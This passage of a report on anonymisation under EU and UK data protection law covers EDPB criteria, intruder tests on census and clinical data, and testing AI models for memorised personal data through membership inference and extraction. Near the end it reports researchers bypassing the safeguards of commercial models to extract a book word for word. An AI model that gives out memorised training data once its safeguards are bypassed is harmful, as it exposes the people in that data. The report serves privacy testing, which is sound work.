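The attacker also has to know which result to trust. In Example 20, an attacker infers the salaries of a large organisation's staff, but the inference succeeds with confidence for only one employee, and the attacker cannot tell which. The EDPB does not count this as a successful attack. By the same reasoning, the two correct matches among 20 in the HHS test might not count in the EU, because an intruder could not have told which two were right.

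### Criteria for testing the data

The draft turns the Working Party's three risks into criteria that a dataset should meet.

No Record Isolation requires that no combination of values in the data is unique to one person. An organisation can generally check this from the file alone. A file with more columns is more likely to fail.

No Linkage concerns whether the data can be matched to information held elsewhere about the same people. An opinion survey without demographic details will probably pass, because nobody else has recorded the answers. Adding random errors to the data is a less reliable defence, and the EDPB cites the Netflix attack on this point.

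No Inference requires that nobody can draw a conclusion from the data that is both "specific" and "meaningful". A specific conclusion is about one identifiable person. A meaningful one could also affect that person's rights or interests, and depends on the data instead of on general knowledge. Suppose that a bank's old loan records show that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay. The bank may conclude that a new applicant with those characteristics is a bad risk, but this does not violate the criterion, because the applicant was never in the records. (One check is to see whether the inference still works after removing the person's record.)

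Totals and averages can fail this criterion too. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 a year in total. An internal report shows that the company has six engineers, five of them in a team that costs €480,000. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. Prompting an AI model can reveal facts about individuals in a similar way, and the EDPB has a separate opinion on such models.

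Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous. If it fails one, the organisation has to examine what an attacker could do with the weakness, because the data may still be anonymous. For example, a record can be unique even when nobody can connect it to a person.

The EDPB offers two ways of applying the criteria. Under the simplified approach, the organisation treats data as personal if anyone at all could identify a person by combining it with other information. The organisation does not have to work out who knows what, but it may protect data that is legally anonymous. Under the contextual approach, it examines each relevant attacker's access, knowledge and resources. This follows the legal standard more closely, but the organisation may overlook an attacker and wrongly declare the data anonymous. The EDPB therefore recommends safety margins for changes in what attackers can do. It also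 suggests combining the approaches, by first looking for any method that works in theory and then asking whether anyone relevant could realistically use it. Only the contextual approach fully states the law, so a failure under the simplified approach does not by itself prove that data is personal.

### One hospital file and three attackers

Suppose the hospital's file of 10,000 patients covers one year of admissions. Each record has a random number and the patient's sex, birth year, postcode area, week of admission and diagnosis. The hospital keeps a separate list that matches the numbers to names. It sends the file to a university institute for the institute's own research, under a contract that forbids re-identification.

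With 52 weeks, two sexes, about 90 birth years and, say, 20 postcode areas, there are roughly 187,000 combinations. Most of the 10,000 records will therefore be unique, and the file fails No Record Isolation. Under the simplified approach, the hospital would treat the file as personal data, because anyone who knew a patient's basic details and week of admission could probably find the record. Under the contextual approach, the hospital has to consider who might know those details.

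The research partner is an institute whose researchers have the file and the skill to search it. They may find names, ages and addresses in public registers, but not weeks of admission. If each postcode area has 20,000 residents, about 110 of them on average share a given sex and birth year, so the researchers will rarely be able to identify a patient from a register alone. Medical confidentiality prevents the hospital from handing over its list of names, and the contract adds a little protection. The file is probably anonymous for the institute.

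The risk of identification must be insignificant for every patient, so the hospital has to remove records that stand out, or make them less precise, before it can call the file anonymous. For example, if a local newspaper reported a patient's car crash, the week of admission is public and the researchers could find the record with a web search. A man of 101 may also stand out, because he may be the only person of his age in his area.

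A woman's neighbour knows her approximate age and saw an ambulance take her away in the second week of March. The neighbour could find her record within minutes with access to the file, but does not have it. As long as the institute keeps the file secure, the EDPB treats access as realistic only for authorised users, so the neighbour does not count as a potential attacker. If the hospital puts the file on its website, the neighbour can open it, and the data is no longer anonymous.

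A leak falls somewhere in between. In the EDPB's Example 22, a research institute accepts that its patient data may leak over a long period, but leaves people who know the patients out of its assessment because it considers a leak unlikely and thinks leaked data is extremely unlikely to reach them. This is a weak point in the draft, because the institute's own list of possible recipients includes hackers who steal and distribute the data, and once the data is on a public website, any neighbour or former partner can search it. The exclusion is reasonable only if leaks are rare and the leaked files stay obscure, and the EDPB does not explain how to estimate the likelihood of either.

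**The criminal group.** A gang could identify all 10,000 patients by stealing the file from the institute and the list of names from the hospital. Both thefts are crimes, and the hospital may assume that the law will deter the gang if both organisations are well protected and there is no evidence of a concrete risk. If gangs have robbed several similar hospitals and this hospital's server is out of date, it cannot assume this, and the file is not anonymous for the gang. The hospital could change this result by securing the server or deleting the list, without changing the file itself.

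A tester who receives only the file and some public records can imitate the research partner. Such a test would show very little about the neighbour, who has private knowledge, and nothing about the security of the hospital's server.

### Differences between the UK and EU attackers

The UK and the EU apply the same wording from Recital 26, and both now judge whether data is personal separately for each independent holder. They would probably reach the same answer for the research partner.

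The neighbour is harder to classify in the UK. The motivated intruder in the ICO's 2012 code starts without prior knowledge but may question people who know the target, so a stranger could learn the week of admission by asking a neighbour. The ICO's current guidance also covers people who already know something about the target, such as someone who knows that Mr Stevens is in hospital because his wife told them. An organisation needs a reasonable basis for thinking that such knowledge creates a significant risk, but publishing the hospital file would very likely fail the test.

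The ICO and the EDPB differ most on when to consider a criminal attacker. The ICO does so mainly when the data is valuable, and the EDPB mainly when there is evidence that the law would not stop one. A valuable file on a secure server may therefore require assuming a stronger attacker in the UK than in the EU, while an unremarkable file on a neglected server may require assuming a stronger one in the EU. The difference is one of emphasis, since the EDPB also considers an attacker's likely gains and the ICO also considers security.

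The EDPB's rule about protecting every individual is stricter than the UK's approach. For large datasets, the ICO suggests considering the risk that an intruder identifies at least one or a few people, then making an overall judgement.

The UK's intruder is easier to use in an attack test, because an organisation can hire a reasonably competent person, give them internet access and a few weeks, and see what they find. It can't do the same with a list that runs from neighbours to foreign intelligence agencies, though the list is better for checking which attackers the organisation has left out.

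The legal scholar Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon has criticised the Court of Justice for neglecting unintended attackers, people the sender never meant to receive the data. The criticism fits *EDPS v SRB*, where the argument was about what the chosen recipient could do, not what someone who stole the comments from it could do. *OC v Commission* only partly answers the criticism, because the journalists in that case were an intended audience. The EDPB's draft goes further by including unauthorised and malicious actors, but it is guidance, and a court could read the law more narrowly.

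### Draft guidelines and a disputed definition

The EDPB closed its consultation on the guidelines on 30 October 2026 and had not published a final version by early December. The final text is meant to replace Opinion 05/2014, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Organisations that judged a dataset anonymous under the old opinion before the new guidelines came out will not have to repeat the assessment, although the EDPB recommends periodic reviews.

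The GDPR's definition of personal data, on which the guidelines rely, may also change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would have added to this definition that data is not necessarily personal for one organisation just because another could identify someone from it. The Commission also wanted the power to decide when data stops being personal after pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes, as the SRB did. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected to both changes. According to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, they argued that a definition should state what personal data is, not what it isn't, and that the Commission should not decide the scope of data protection law.

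The member states largely agreed. The negotiating position they announced in October 2026 keeps the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They also want new wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). An earlier draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, would have moved part of Recital 26 into the binding text, including the reference to means reasonably likely to be used.

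The wording could affect which attackers the law takes into account. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) quotes a recital from the Council's draft under which an organisation would assess identifiability by its own "actual technical, organisational and legal capabilities". Read literally, the recital would make the hospital file anonymous for the institute even if a criminal group could easily steal both the file and the list of names. A recital cannot override the binding text, but courts would use it to interpret that text. Negotiations on the final law cannot start until the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

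## Intruder tests on real data and how regulators judged them

In 2005 the ProLife Alliance, a British anti-abortion group, asked the Department of Health for detailed abortion statistics. The department withheld the smallest counts because it feared they could reveal facts about individual women, and in 2011 it lost in the High Court. According to Tudor, Cornish and Spicer's *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* (2013), a key reason was that the department had no practical evidence that anyone could re-identify the women. The ICO cited the case in 2012, when it recommended its motivated intruder test.

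### The 2011 census test

Before the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) published local tables from the 2011 census, it asked 18 people to try to identify someone in them. The smallest areas had as few as 40 households, so a table might show just one widowed man in his thirties. To protect people like him, ONS had swapped some households, mostly unusual ones, with similar households elsewhere. A count of one could therefore be someone who lived in the area or someone swapped in from another. ONS aimed for "sufficient uncertainty", which Tudor and colleagues take to mean, at a minimum, that most claimed identifications should be wrong.

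The unpublished tables were secret, so the intruders had to be ONS staff or contractors with security clearance. Only two had significant experience in protecting statistics. ONS picked 89 tables, mostly the riskiest. After a 20-minute briefing, each intruder spent about three and a half hours on the tables for an area they had chosen, often their own. They had the tables on one laptop and the internet on another, and could spend up to £50 on websites that sell personal details.

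An intruder claimed an identification by writing down a name and address, the table cell, and how confident they were. ONS traced the cell to its underlying record and then to the scanned census form, and checked whether the name and address matched. The intruders made more than 50 claims, and the published breakdowns imply that about 45% were correct.

| Intruder's confidence | Share of claims that were correct |
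|---|---|
| 80% or more | 47% |
| 60–79% | 67% |
| 40–59% | 38% |
| 20–39% | 11% |
| Under 20% | None |

Tudor and colleagues considered this a good result because even the most confident intruders were wrong more often than right. But intruders who were 60–79% confident were right two thirds of the time, so they judged their own accuracy well. ONS did not publish the number of claims in each confidence band, and the lower accuracy in the top band may be due to chance.

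The checking rule also lowered the score. If ONS had swapped an intruder's neighbour with a similar person from another area, it would count the intruder's claim as wrong, even though the table still described the neighbour correctly. ONS reasoned that anything further the intruder inferred from other tables would probably be false.

The 45% success rate is less alarming than it sounds, because in all but one of the claims the intruder said they knew the person. Intruders were right 61% of the time about themselves or their families and 36% of the time about neighbours. Very few claims gave the intruder new information, and some of those were wrong. The only claim that started from information on the internet was also wrong.

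Tudor and colleagues conclude that identifying anyone in the tables without personal knowledge is virtually impossible. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the intruders could look people up only one at a time. An attacker with a commercial database could compare a whole neighbourhood with the tables at once. *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* summarises a later UK test on the Labour Force Survey, in which 12% of suspected matches were correct when the intruders used information from the web and 28% when they used commercial data.

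ONS also used the test results to decide which tables to review first. More than half of the claims came from a handful of tables, nearly all of which included age and sex. However, the results apply only to the way ONS published the 2011 census tables. For the 2021 census, ONS let users build their own tables, which makes it easier to expose someone by comparing two slightly different ones. The 2011 intruders had few similar tables to compare, so their results provide little evidence about this kind of attack. ONS now also makes small random changes to about 14% of the counts in a typical dataset.

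### The 0.09 threshold

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, and its counterpart Health Canada publish reports of the clinical trials behind new drugs. These reports can describe individual patients' medical histories and side effects, so the drug company has to anonymise them first. Both agencies accept a re-identification probability of up to 0.09.

That is about 1 in 11. If a patient looks the same in the report as ten other people, an intruder who knows she is one of the 11 and picks a record at random will be right one time in 11. The number probably comes from a convention in US health statistics. Medicare, the public insurer for older and disabled people, does not release counts of 1 to 10 patients, so the smallest group anyone can see has 11. The convention is a rule of thumb for table cells, and nobody derived it from what attackers achieve or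 how much harm they do.

The figure of 0.09 is the chance that an intruder succeeds if one tries and already knows the details that the report gives about the patient. It is not her overall chance of exposure, because for most patients nobody will try. But it is the relevant figure for a patient whose former husband is looking for her record.

It also matters whether the threshold applies to the average patient or the most exposed one. In a trial with 598 patients, the average risk could stay below 0.09 even if an intruder could identify 50 of them with certainty, provided the risk to the others was close to zero. The EDPB's draft guidelines would not allow this, since they require the risk to be insignificant for every person. It is less clear whether they would accept a risk of 0.09, or about 1 in 11, for everyone. That is high for an insignificant risk, but the EDPB does not count an inference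 as a successful attack if the attacker can't tell whether it is right.

Few companies had used the threshold by 2018. Of the submissions EMA had published, 10% relied on a calculated probability, while 61% rated the risk in words such as "low" or "medium".

### An intruder test on a clinical trial

*Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* describes a test of the threshold on the report of a trial of nepafenac, an eye drop, in diabetic patients who had cataract surgery. The company Privacy Analytics anonymised the report by deleting details or making them less precise until the upper end of its risk estimate was at most 0.09. A team from another company, Good Research, then tried to name the 500 participants who lived in the United States.

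Among other methods, the team searched social media, death records and voter rolls, and filed freedom of information requests. After 145 hours of work, it had six suspected matches, or about one for every 24 hours worked. Four came from death records and two from posts on Facebook and Reddit. On a five-point confidence scale, the team gave four of the six matches the lowest score and two the second lowest.

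Nobody checked the matches. Drug companies receive trial data with codes in place of names, so checking would have meant asking the clinics years after the trial. In the census test, claims with such low confidence were correct 0% and 11% of the time, which suggests that the team probably identified nobody. The death record results are more worrying than the total of six, because only five participants had died and the team found a possible name for four people this way.

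The study concludes that the agencies' guidance can protect patients adequately, but its result supports only the narrower conclusion that this team could not confidently name anyone in this report. The 0.09 estimate assumes an intruder who already knows a patient's details, whereas the team had to find those details. Without running the same search on a less protected version of the report, nobody can tell whether the anonymisation stopped the team or whether people in eye-drop trials leave few traces online. The authors included employees of Privacy Analytics and of Novartis, whose subsidiary had sponsored the trial.

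According to the study, its result should not be applied to rare diseases or to reports anonymised by less experienced teams. Other publications about the same trial can add to the risk. *Data privacy protection in scientific publications*, an analysis by a drug company, found several cases in which combining a journal manuscript with public regulatory documents made participants easier to identify.

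### Attackers who are hard to recruit

The testers obeyed the law and stopped when their time ran out, but a criminal might buy stolen records to match against the data, and someone with a grudge might spend months on one person. The 18 census intruders also represent only a small sample of the ways people might attack a table. ONS employed all but one of them and had an interest in the result.

Another gap is insiders who have seen the original data. Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026), in *Radiologists’ memory as a data protection risk*, tested whether radiologists recognise patients from chest X-rays. The radiologists first read ten X-rays labelled with invented names. At least a day later, they saw twelve more, including six new images of patients from the first set, and said which patients they remembered.

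The analysis covers 33 radiologists. They remembered half of the repeat patients, but also said they remembered 20% of the patients they had never seen. They recalled a correct identifier for five of the 198 repeat images (2.5%). The study's main figure of 1.3% also counts images of new patients, for whom there was nothing to recall. In three of the five cases, the identifier was only the patient's place in the first series of ten, which a random guess would get right one time in ten.

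Fink and colleagues call the design a worst case because the gap was short and half of the patients were repeats. It is a good test of accidental recognition, which often worries ethics committees. But the radiologists didn't know during the first session that anyone would test their memory, and they had never met the patients. A doctor who once treated a patient with an unusual injury and now wants to find that patient's scan would have a much better chance.

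### Two decisions from 2023

Courts and regulators have given intruder tests very different weight. In a 2019 case involving the University of Bristol, a UK tribunal relied mainly on the outcome of such a test to decide whether information was personal data, according to *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report*. In Italy, a company lost its case even though it had test results.

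The company Thin collected patient data from Italian family doctors for medical research. Software on the doctors' computers replaced each patient's identity with a random code and scrambled the code again. It also reduced birth dates to years and grouped height and weight into broad bands. *Did I Really Anonymize That Data?* (2023), an account of the case by the law firm Trevisan & Cuonzo, adds that an independent company then tried to re-identify the data and discarded anything that looked risky. Stalla-Bourdillon's *Identifiability, as a Data Risk* (2025) describes a report that Thin gave the Italian data protection authority on re-identification tests of three datasets.

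In June 2023 the authority nevertheless decided that the data was personal and fined Thin €15,000. Each patient's information was still grouped under a single code, and the authority held that this singled the patient out even if Thin could not learn who they were. The tests measured whether someone could identify a patient, so even well-run tests could not have resolved this objection.

Trevisan & Cuonzo argue that the authority misread the law. Under Recital 26, whether a person is identifiable depends on the means reasonably likely to be used, and the firm says the authority named no such means. A permanent code is a good reason for concern because it links a patient's visits into a history that may be unique even if every visit is ordinary. The Netflix ratings had the same weakness. That risk is a reason to examine how an attacker could learn enough of the history to find the patient,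 which the authority did not do, according to the firm.

Thin appealed. Its evidence might count for more today, because under the EDPB's draft a dataset that fails No Record Isolation can still be anonymous if the organisation shows that no relevant attacker could use the weakness.

The French authority, CNIL, decided the Doctissimo case in May 2023. Doctissimo ran a health website with quizzes, and a contractor kept the results for 24 months with users' IP addresses, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The contractor had hashed the addresses, turning each into a fixed string of characters that nobody can directly convert back.

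Hashing protects data poorly when there are few possible inputs. There are about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, and a computer can hash all of them and see which result matches a stored string. CNIL pointed out that Doctissimo knew how the contractor had hashed the addresses and could recover them this way. The company also claimed to have anonymised old forum posts, but it had replaced only the user names. The posts themselves could contain identifying details, as the AOL search queries did.

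Stalla-Bourdillon concludes that an organisation cannot defend a claim of anonymity by saying that nobody has demonstrated a risk of re-identification. Doctissimo had not shown that it had thoroughly assessed the risk itself. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued CNIL ruling in investigation into DOCTISSIMO over alleged GDPR violations* puts the data protection fine at €280,000, but the fine also covered other violations, such as poor security, so its size does not show how seriously CNIL took the failed anonymisation.

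### Who has to prove anonymity

Under the GDPR's accountability principle, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the law. This duty covers the act of anonymising personal data, although the GDPR does not apply to the anonymous data that results. In the UK, the ICO likewise says that organisations must be able to demonstrate that sharing the data will not improperly disclose personal data, and must document and justify a decision that data is anonymous.

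The strongest reason for this rule is that the holder has the original data and knows how it changed them, while an authority would have to reconstruct both before it could attack the result. The rule also gives the holder a reason to test the data before releasing them. But nobody can prove that every possible attack will fail, so a strict authority could reject any evidence as incomplete.

In his February 2025 opinion to the Court of Justice in *EDPS v SRB*, Advocate General Spielmann put more of the burden of proof on the authority. He wrote that the European Data Protection Supervisor should have shown "for what reason, legal or technical" the SRB's coding of the comments was not enough to make them anonymous for Deloitte. Stalla-Bourdillon considers this a problem and sees the Italian and French decisions as confirming that the burden is on the holder.

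The court's judgment of September 2025 left open who had to prove anonymity, because the outcome did not depend on it. The SRB lost because it had not told people about Deloitte, which it had to do even if the comments were anonymous for Deloitte.

The choice between these rules would matter more for Thin than for Doctissimo. In Doctissimo, CNIL described a specific method that would recover the IP addresses, so its finding on them would probably stand even if the authority had the burden of proof. In Thin, the Italian authority named no method, if Trevisan & Cuonzo describe its reasoning correctly, and would have had to do more under that rule. As a workable compromise, the holder could present a documented assessment, including any tests, and the authority would then have to name a realistic attack that the assessment missed or underestimated.

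This would be harder to apply to an organisation that receives data someone else has anonymised, because it may not know what the original looked like. The ICO expects both the supplier and the recipient to assess the risk. A recipient that finds it can identify people must treat the data as personal and tell the supplier. Thin was in the recipient's position and argued that its contracts made the doctors responsible for the anonymisation. Stalla-Bourdillon suggests that this refusal to take responsibility may explain why the authority was so severe.

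## Testing whether an AI model is anonymous

An organisation that cannot share its records may want to share an AI model trained on them instead. Although the model's weights are numbers rather than records, the model can still be personal data if someone can use it to recover information about the people in the training data.

Training adjusts the weights until the model reproduces patterns in the data. A good model generalises, meaning it learns what many records have in common and applies this to new cases, but it may also memorise details of particular records. CNIL's *Test de la librairie PANAME* (2026), which invites organisations to try the French authority's testing software, gives the example of a model that learns what human faces look like but also retains the exact face of individual no. 4589.

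### Membership inference and extraction

In membership inference, a tester guesses whether a given record was in the training data. Suppose a hospital's model predicts whether a patient has a certain disease. The tester enters Mr X's record, and the model returns "ill: 99.8%, healthy: 0.2%". Models tend to give more confident predictions for records they were trained on, so the tester uses the 99.8% as a score and guesses that every record scoring above some threshold was in the training data. In a stronger version, the tester also trains several stand-in models (shadow models) to learn how predictions differ between records that were in a model's training data and records that were not.

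Suppose the tester runs the attack on 1,000 training records and 1,000 other records, and it flags 50 of the first group and one of the second. Its true positive rate is 5% and its false positive rate is 0.1%. Over all 2,000 records it guesses correctly 52% of the time, barely better than chance. But 50 of its 51 flags are correct, and the average accuracy doesn't show the risk to those 50 people. Brännvall and colleagues therefore suggest reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate.

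An attacker outside the hospital will usually face many more non-members than members. In the table, both rates stay the same and only the mix of candidates changes.

| Candidates who were in the training data | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 50 | 1 | 98% |
| 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) | 50 | 9 | 85% |
| 1,000 of 100,000 (1%) | 50 | 99 | 34% |

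*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) gives the share of correct flags as p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR), where p is the share of members among the candidates, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate.

In an extraction attack, the tester tries to recover the training data itself from the model. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual test for a language model. The tester enters the first 50 tokens of a passage from the training data and counts a success if the model continues with exactly the next 50 tokens.

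A test that requires an exact match can miss a lot of extractable text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a book passage for which the measured probability of the exact continuation was zero, but the probability of a continuation within five small edits was 86%. If the passage were a patient's medical history, a few changed words might not protect the patient at all.

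### What the EDPB asks for

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB when an AI model counts as anonymous, because national authorities had no common position. The EDPB answered that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Under the opinion, a model built to provide personal data from its training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous. Other models may still have personal data "absorbed" in their parameters, so authorities have to judge them case by case.

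Paragraph 43 sets two conditions for anonymity. The likelihood of extracting training subjects' personal data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, "intentionally or not". Both conditions apply to every person whose data was used in training. The second covers an ordinary user who comes across someone's phone number by accident, so a developer also needs to know what personal data the model outputs in normal use. A filter on the model's answers may help meet the second condition but not the first, because someone who has the weights can run the model without the filter.

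Under paragraph 46, authorities may expect more testing and greater resistance to attacks for a public model than for one that only a company's employees can use, because unknown people can attack a public model in unknown ways. The developer of an internal model must still consider outsiders who might get hold of it.

Paragraph 55 lists attacks that tests could cover, including membership inference, regurgitation of training data, attribute inference (filling in a missing detail about a person), and model inversion and reconstruction (attempts to recover training data from the model). The EDPB warns that if a model withstands the best attacks known at the time, this "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks".

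Under paragraph 58, the developer's file should ideally include the test results and state who tested the model, when, how and how extensively. It should also describe the attackers the developer considered. If an authority cannot confirm from the file that the developer took effective measures, it may find a breach of the accountability principle. In practice this puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the EDPB gives no figure for an "insignificant" likelihood and no minimum set of attacks.

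### Hamburg's dissent

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued that no language model stores personal data. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) points out that a model splits text into tokens, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model stores only mathematical relationships between such fragments, which in Hamburg's view do not relate to any person. If so, what an attacker could do would make no difference to whether the model stores personal data.

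This argument rests on a confusion between how a model stores information and what information it stores. If a model reliably follows a private person's name with her address, it stores her address in some form. The EDPB therefore considers that information can relate to a person even when only a machine can read it.

Hamburg's better argument was that attacks take expertise and time, may be illegal, and require the training data to tell a memorised fact from an invented one. Under the *Breyer* judgment, prohibited or disproportionately difficult methods do not count as means of identifying someone. But the strength of this argument depends on the model and the attacker, so it supports testing each model, not a general rule that language models fall outside data protection law.

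The Hamburg authority apparently gave up its position in May 2025, at a Cologne court hearing on Meta's plan to train AI on Facebook and Instagram posts. Pesch's *AI hot mess* reports this, citing two people who were present. The authority's own account of the hearing, in HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, does not mention the change, but it says that the data of millions of people has irrevocably flowed into the model. Germany's federal authority, BfDI (2025), states that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

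### The French guidance and test library

The French data protection authority, CNIL, has turned the EDPB's opinion into a procedure. In *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), it tells developers to examine every model trained on personal data and expects most developers to run attack tests. Warning signs include names or exact birth dates in the training data, rare or duplicated records, many parameters relative to the amount of data, and published attacks on similar models.

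A single warning sign can be enough to require testing. In one of CNIL's examples, a model predicts lung cancer risk from air pollution, and its training data includes very few patients from some districts. An attacker might use the model's scores to find out whether one of those patients has cancer, so the developer has to test the model. A developer who finds no warning signs still has to look further.

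CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a language model on medical reports, and simple queries then extract personal data from the public text the model was first trained on. The hospital can stop testing and treat the medical reports as equally exposed, or it can run more difficult attacks to find out whether the reports are better protected, which affects the safeguards it will need.

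Few companies have the expertise to run such attacks. The methods are scattered across research papers, the researchers' code often needs a lot of work before a company can use it, and nobody has standardised the tests. In June 2025 CNIL therefore began building PANAME, a software library of attacks, with the French cybersecurity agency and other public bodies. They invited organisations to try it from April 2026 and planned to publish it in the autumn. A shared library should make results easier to compare. It could also lead developers to prepare for the attacks in the library and neglect others, which is the danger the EDPB warned about.

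### How serious the attacks are

Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that regulators overestimate these attacks. In his example, Alice wants to know whether her neighbour Neil's data helped train a model. She finds that a record with Neil's age, job and postcode was in the training data. Unless the training data covers the whole population, the record could belong to someone else with the same details, and Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If the data covers the whole population, Alice already knew that Neil was in it. She could then learn his income only if everyone with his details earns about the same.

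Jebreel and colleagues, who include Domingo-Ferrer, reviewed the best-known membership inference attacks on classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. They set five conditions for a real threat:

- The training data must allow the attacker to learn something sensitive with certainty.
- The model must not overfit: its accuracy on training data may be at most 10 percentage points higher than on new data.
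- Its accuracy must be within 5% of the best available model's.
- At least 95% of the attack's flags must be correct when 10% of the candidates are members, and the attack must find some members with almost no false positives.
- The attack must be affordable, which they doubt if it requires training several extra models.

No attack they reviewed met all five conditions. By their formula, the condition on correct flags requires a true positive rate at least 171 times the false positive rate. In the hospital example above, it is only 50 times as high.

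The review is good evidence that an impressive laboratory result may mean little for a well-built classifier. But its first condition is too strict. It requires training data that covers a whole population, and membership is then trivial by the review's own account, so hardly any attack could qualify. The legal test is whether the likelihood of identification is insignificant, so an attack can count against anonymity without identifying anyone with certainty. Neil's defence is also weaker if Alice has his full medical record, because few other people would match it.

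The assumed 10% can also be wrong. If Alice knows that Neil attended a clinic where half the patients have a certain disease, and the hospital trained its model only on the patients who have it, the first row of the table applies and a flag is 98% reliable. The resources an attack needs also depend on the target. Almost no one can train several copies of a leading language model, but a small hospital classifier may take minutes to train.

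*Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) comes to the opposite conclusion about a different kind of model, one that is trained on real records and generates synthetic ones. Half of the leading vendors of synthetic data support their privacy claims only by measuring how similar the synthetic records are to the real ones. In a typical check, the synthetic records pass if they are no closer to the training records than a set of real records that the vendor kept out of training.

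Such a check covers one dataset and relies on an average or another single statistic, so a dataset can pass even if it contains a few near-copies of real patients' records. Many vendors now let customers query the model and generate as many datasets as they like. Ganev and De Cristofaro conclude that claims of anonymity should be tested with state-of-the-art attacks on the model itself, including attacks by people who can see its weights.

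Both sides can be right, because a weak attack on a well-built classifier is no evidence that a model designed to produce realistic records is safe. Jebreel and colleagues ask whether membership inference would harm anyone in practice, while Ganev and De Cristofaro use it mainly to detect whether a model leaks. A developer can treat a positive result as a reason to investigate without assuming that an outsider could exploit it.

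### Extraction from commercial models

Domingo-Ferrer also doubts that attackers can reconstruct training data. Finding a record by trying every possibility is like guessing a random encryption key, and is infeasible if the record contains at least 64 bits of information. This argument does not apply if the model outputs the text, because the attacker then does not have to guess it.

Ahmed and colleagues showed this on four commercial language models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but Gemini and Grok produced the text without this step. Each figure comes from one run with settings chosen for that model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by risk.

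Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. A tester who tried only a few of the other books could have concluded that these models memorise very little. The choice of records matters just as much when testing for personal data, because the law protects the most exposed person.

A famous book is also relatively easy to extract, because the internet contains many copies of it and models are more likely to memorise duplicated text. The result therefore does not show that anyone could extract a private person's medical history, which might appear in the training data only once. It does refute the idea that language models retain only fragments of their training data, and it shows that the safeguards of commercial models did not reliably stop them from outputting memorised text.

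### Releasing weights or answering queries

Suppose a software company wants to use the hospital's disease model. The hospital can either send the company the weights or keep them and answer the company's queries. A company with the weights can run unlimited queries and inspect the model's internal workings, so a test has to let the attacker do both. If the hospital keeps the weights, it decides who may send queries, how many they may send, and whether the answers include a confidence score or only "ill" or "healthy".

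Testers can apply these limits when they test the service, but they should not rely on them completely. Brännvall and colleagues note that an attacker can spread queries over many accounts, and that some attacks succeed even without confidence scores. CNIL adds that testers should try to gain access to the model itself through the service.

The EDPB requires anyone assessing a model to consider direct access to it, so even good controls on the service do not make the model anonymous. CNIL accepts that *using* a service may fall outside the GDPR even when the model behind it contains personal data. But the provider must show that users have no realistic way to extract the data, and CNIL requires attack tests in every such case.

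If someone invents a better attack after release, the hospital can close a query service to stop new queries, though users keep the answers they already have. It cannot recall released weights, so its tests before releasing them have to leave a margin for future attacks. One option is to give the test attacker more information and computing power than any real attacker is likely to have. Brännvall and colleagues point out that this may still not cover a better method of attack.

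They also find that the EDPB's draft guidelines leave important questions about AI models open. For example, the draft includes a check of whether an inference still works after removing a person's record, but does not specify whether to run it on a model's weights or on its answers. The choice could decide the outcome, because a trace of one patient might be detectable in the weights but not in answers that say only "ill" or "healthy".

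It is also unclear how much a test can show about a single person, since attack tests get most of their statistical power from pooling many records. Brännvall and colleagues describe a company that tests its model, finds no significant leakage overall and releases it. One person then withdraws consent and asks the company to erase their data. The earlier test provides little information about that person, and if the company has since deleted the training data, it can no longer check what difference their record made to the model.

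## What AI safety rules ask developers to show

The EDPB's opinion on AI models sets a threshold, an "insignificant" likelihood of extracting personal data. AI safety rules are newer and rarely set one. Some require a result, such as a system that withstands attacks, while others require a process, such as testing, or only require the developer to publish its plans.

The type of rule determines how a red-team report bears on compliance. If the rule requires a result, the report is evidence of whether the developer achieved it. If the rule requires a process, running the test is part of complying, whatever the outcome. If the rule requires only publication, the report matters mainly when the developer promised to run the test or misdescribes the results.

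### Articles 15 and 55 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals with attacks in two articles. Article 15 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The attacks it lists include tampering with training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality, which would cover the extraction attacks described in the previous section. But the protection only has to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and the article doesn't specify a level of protection or a test for it.

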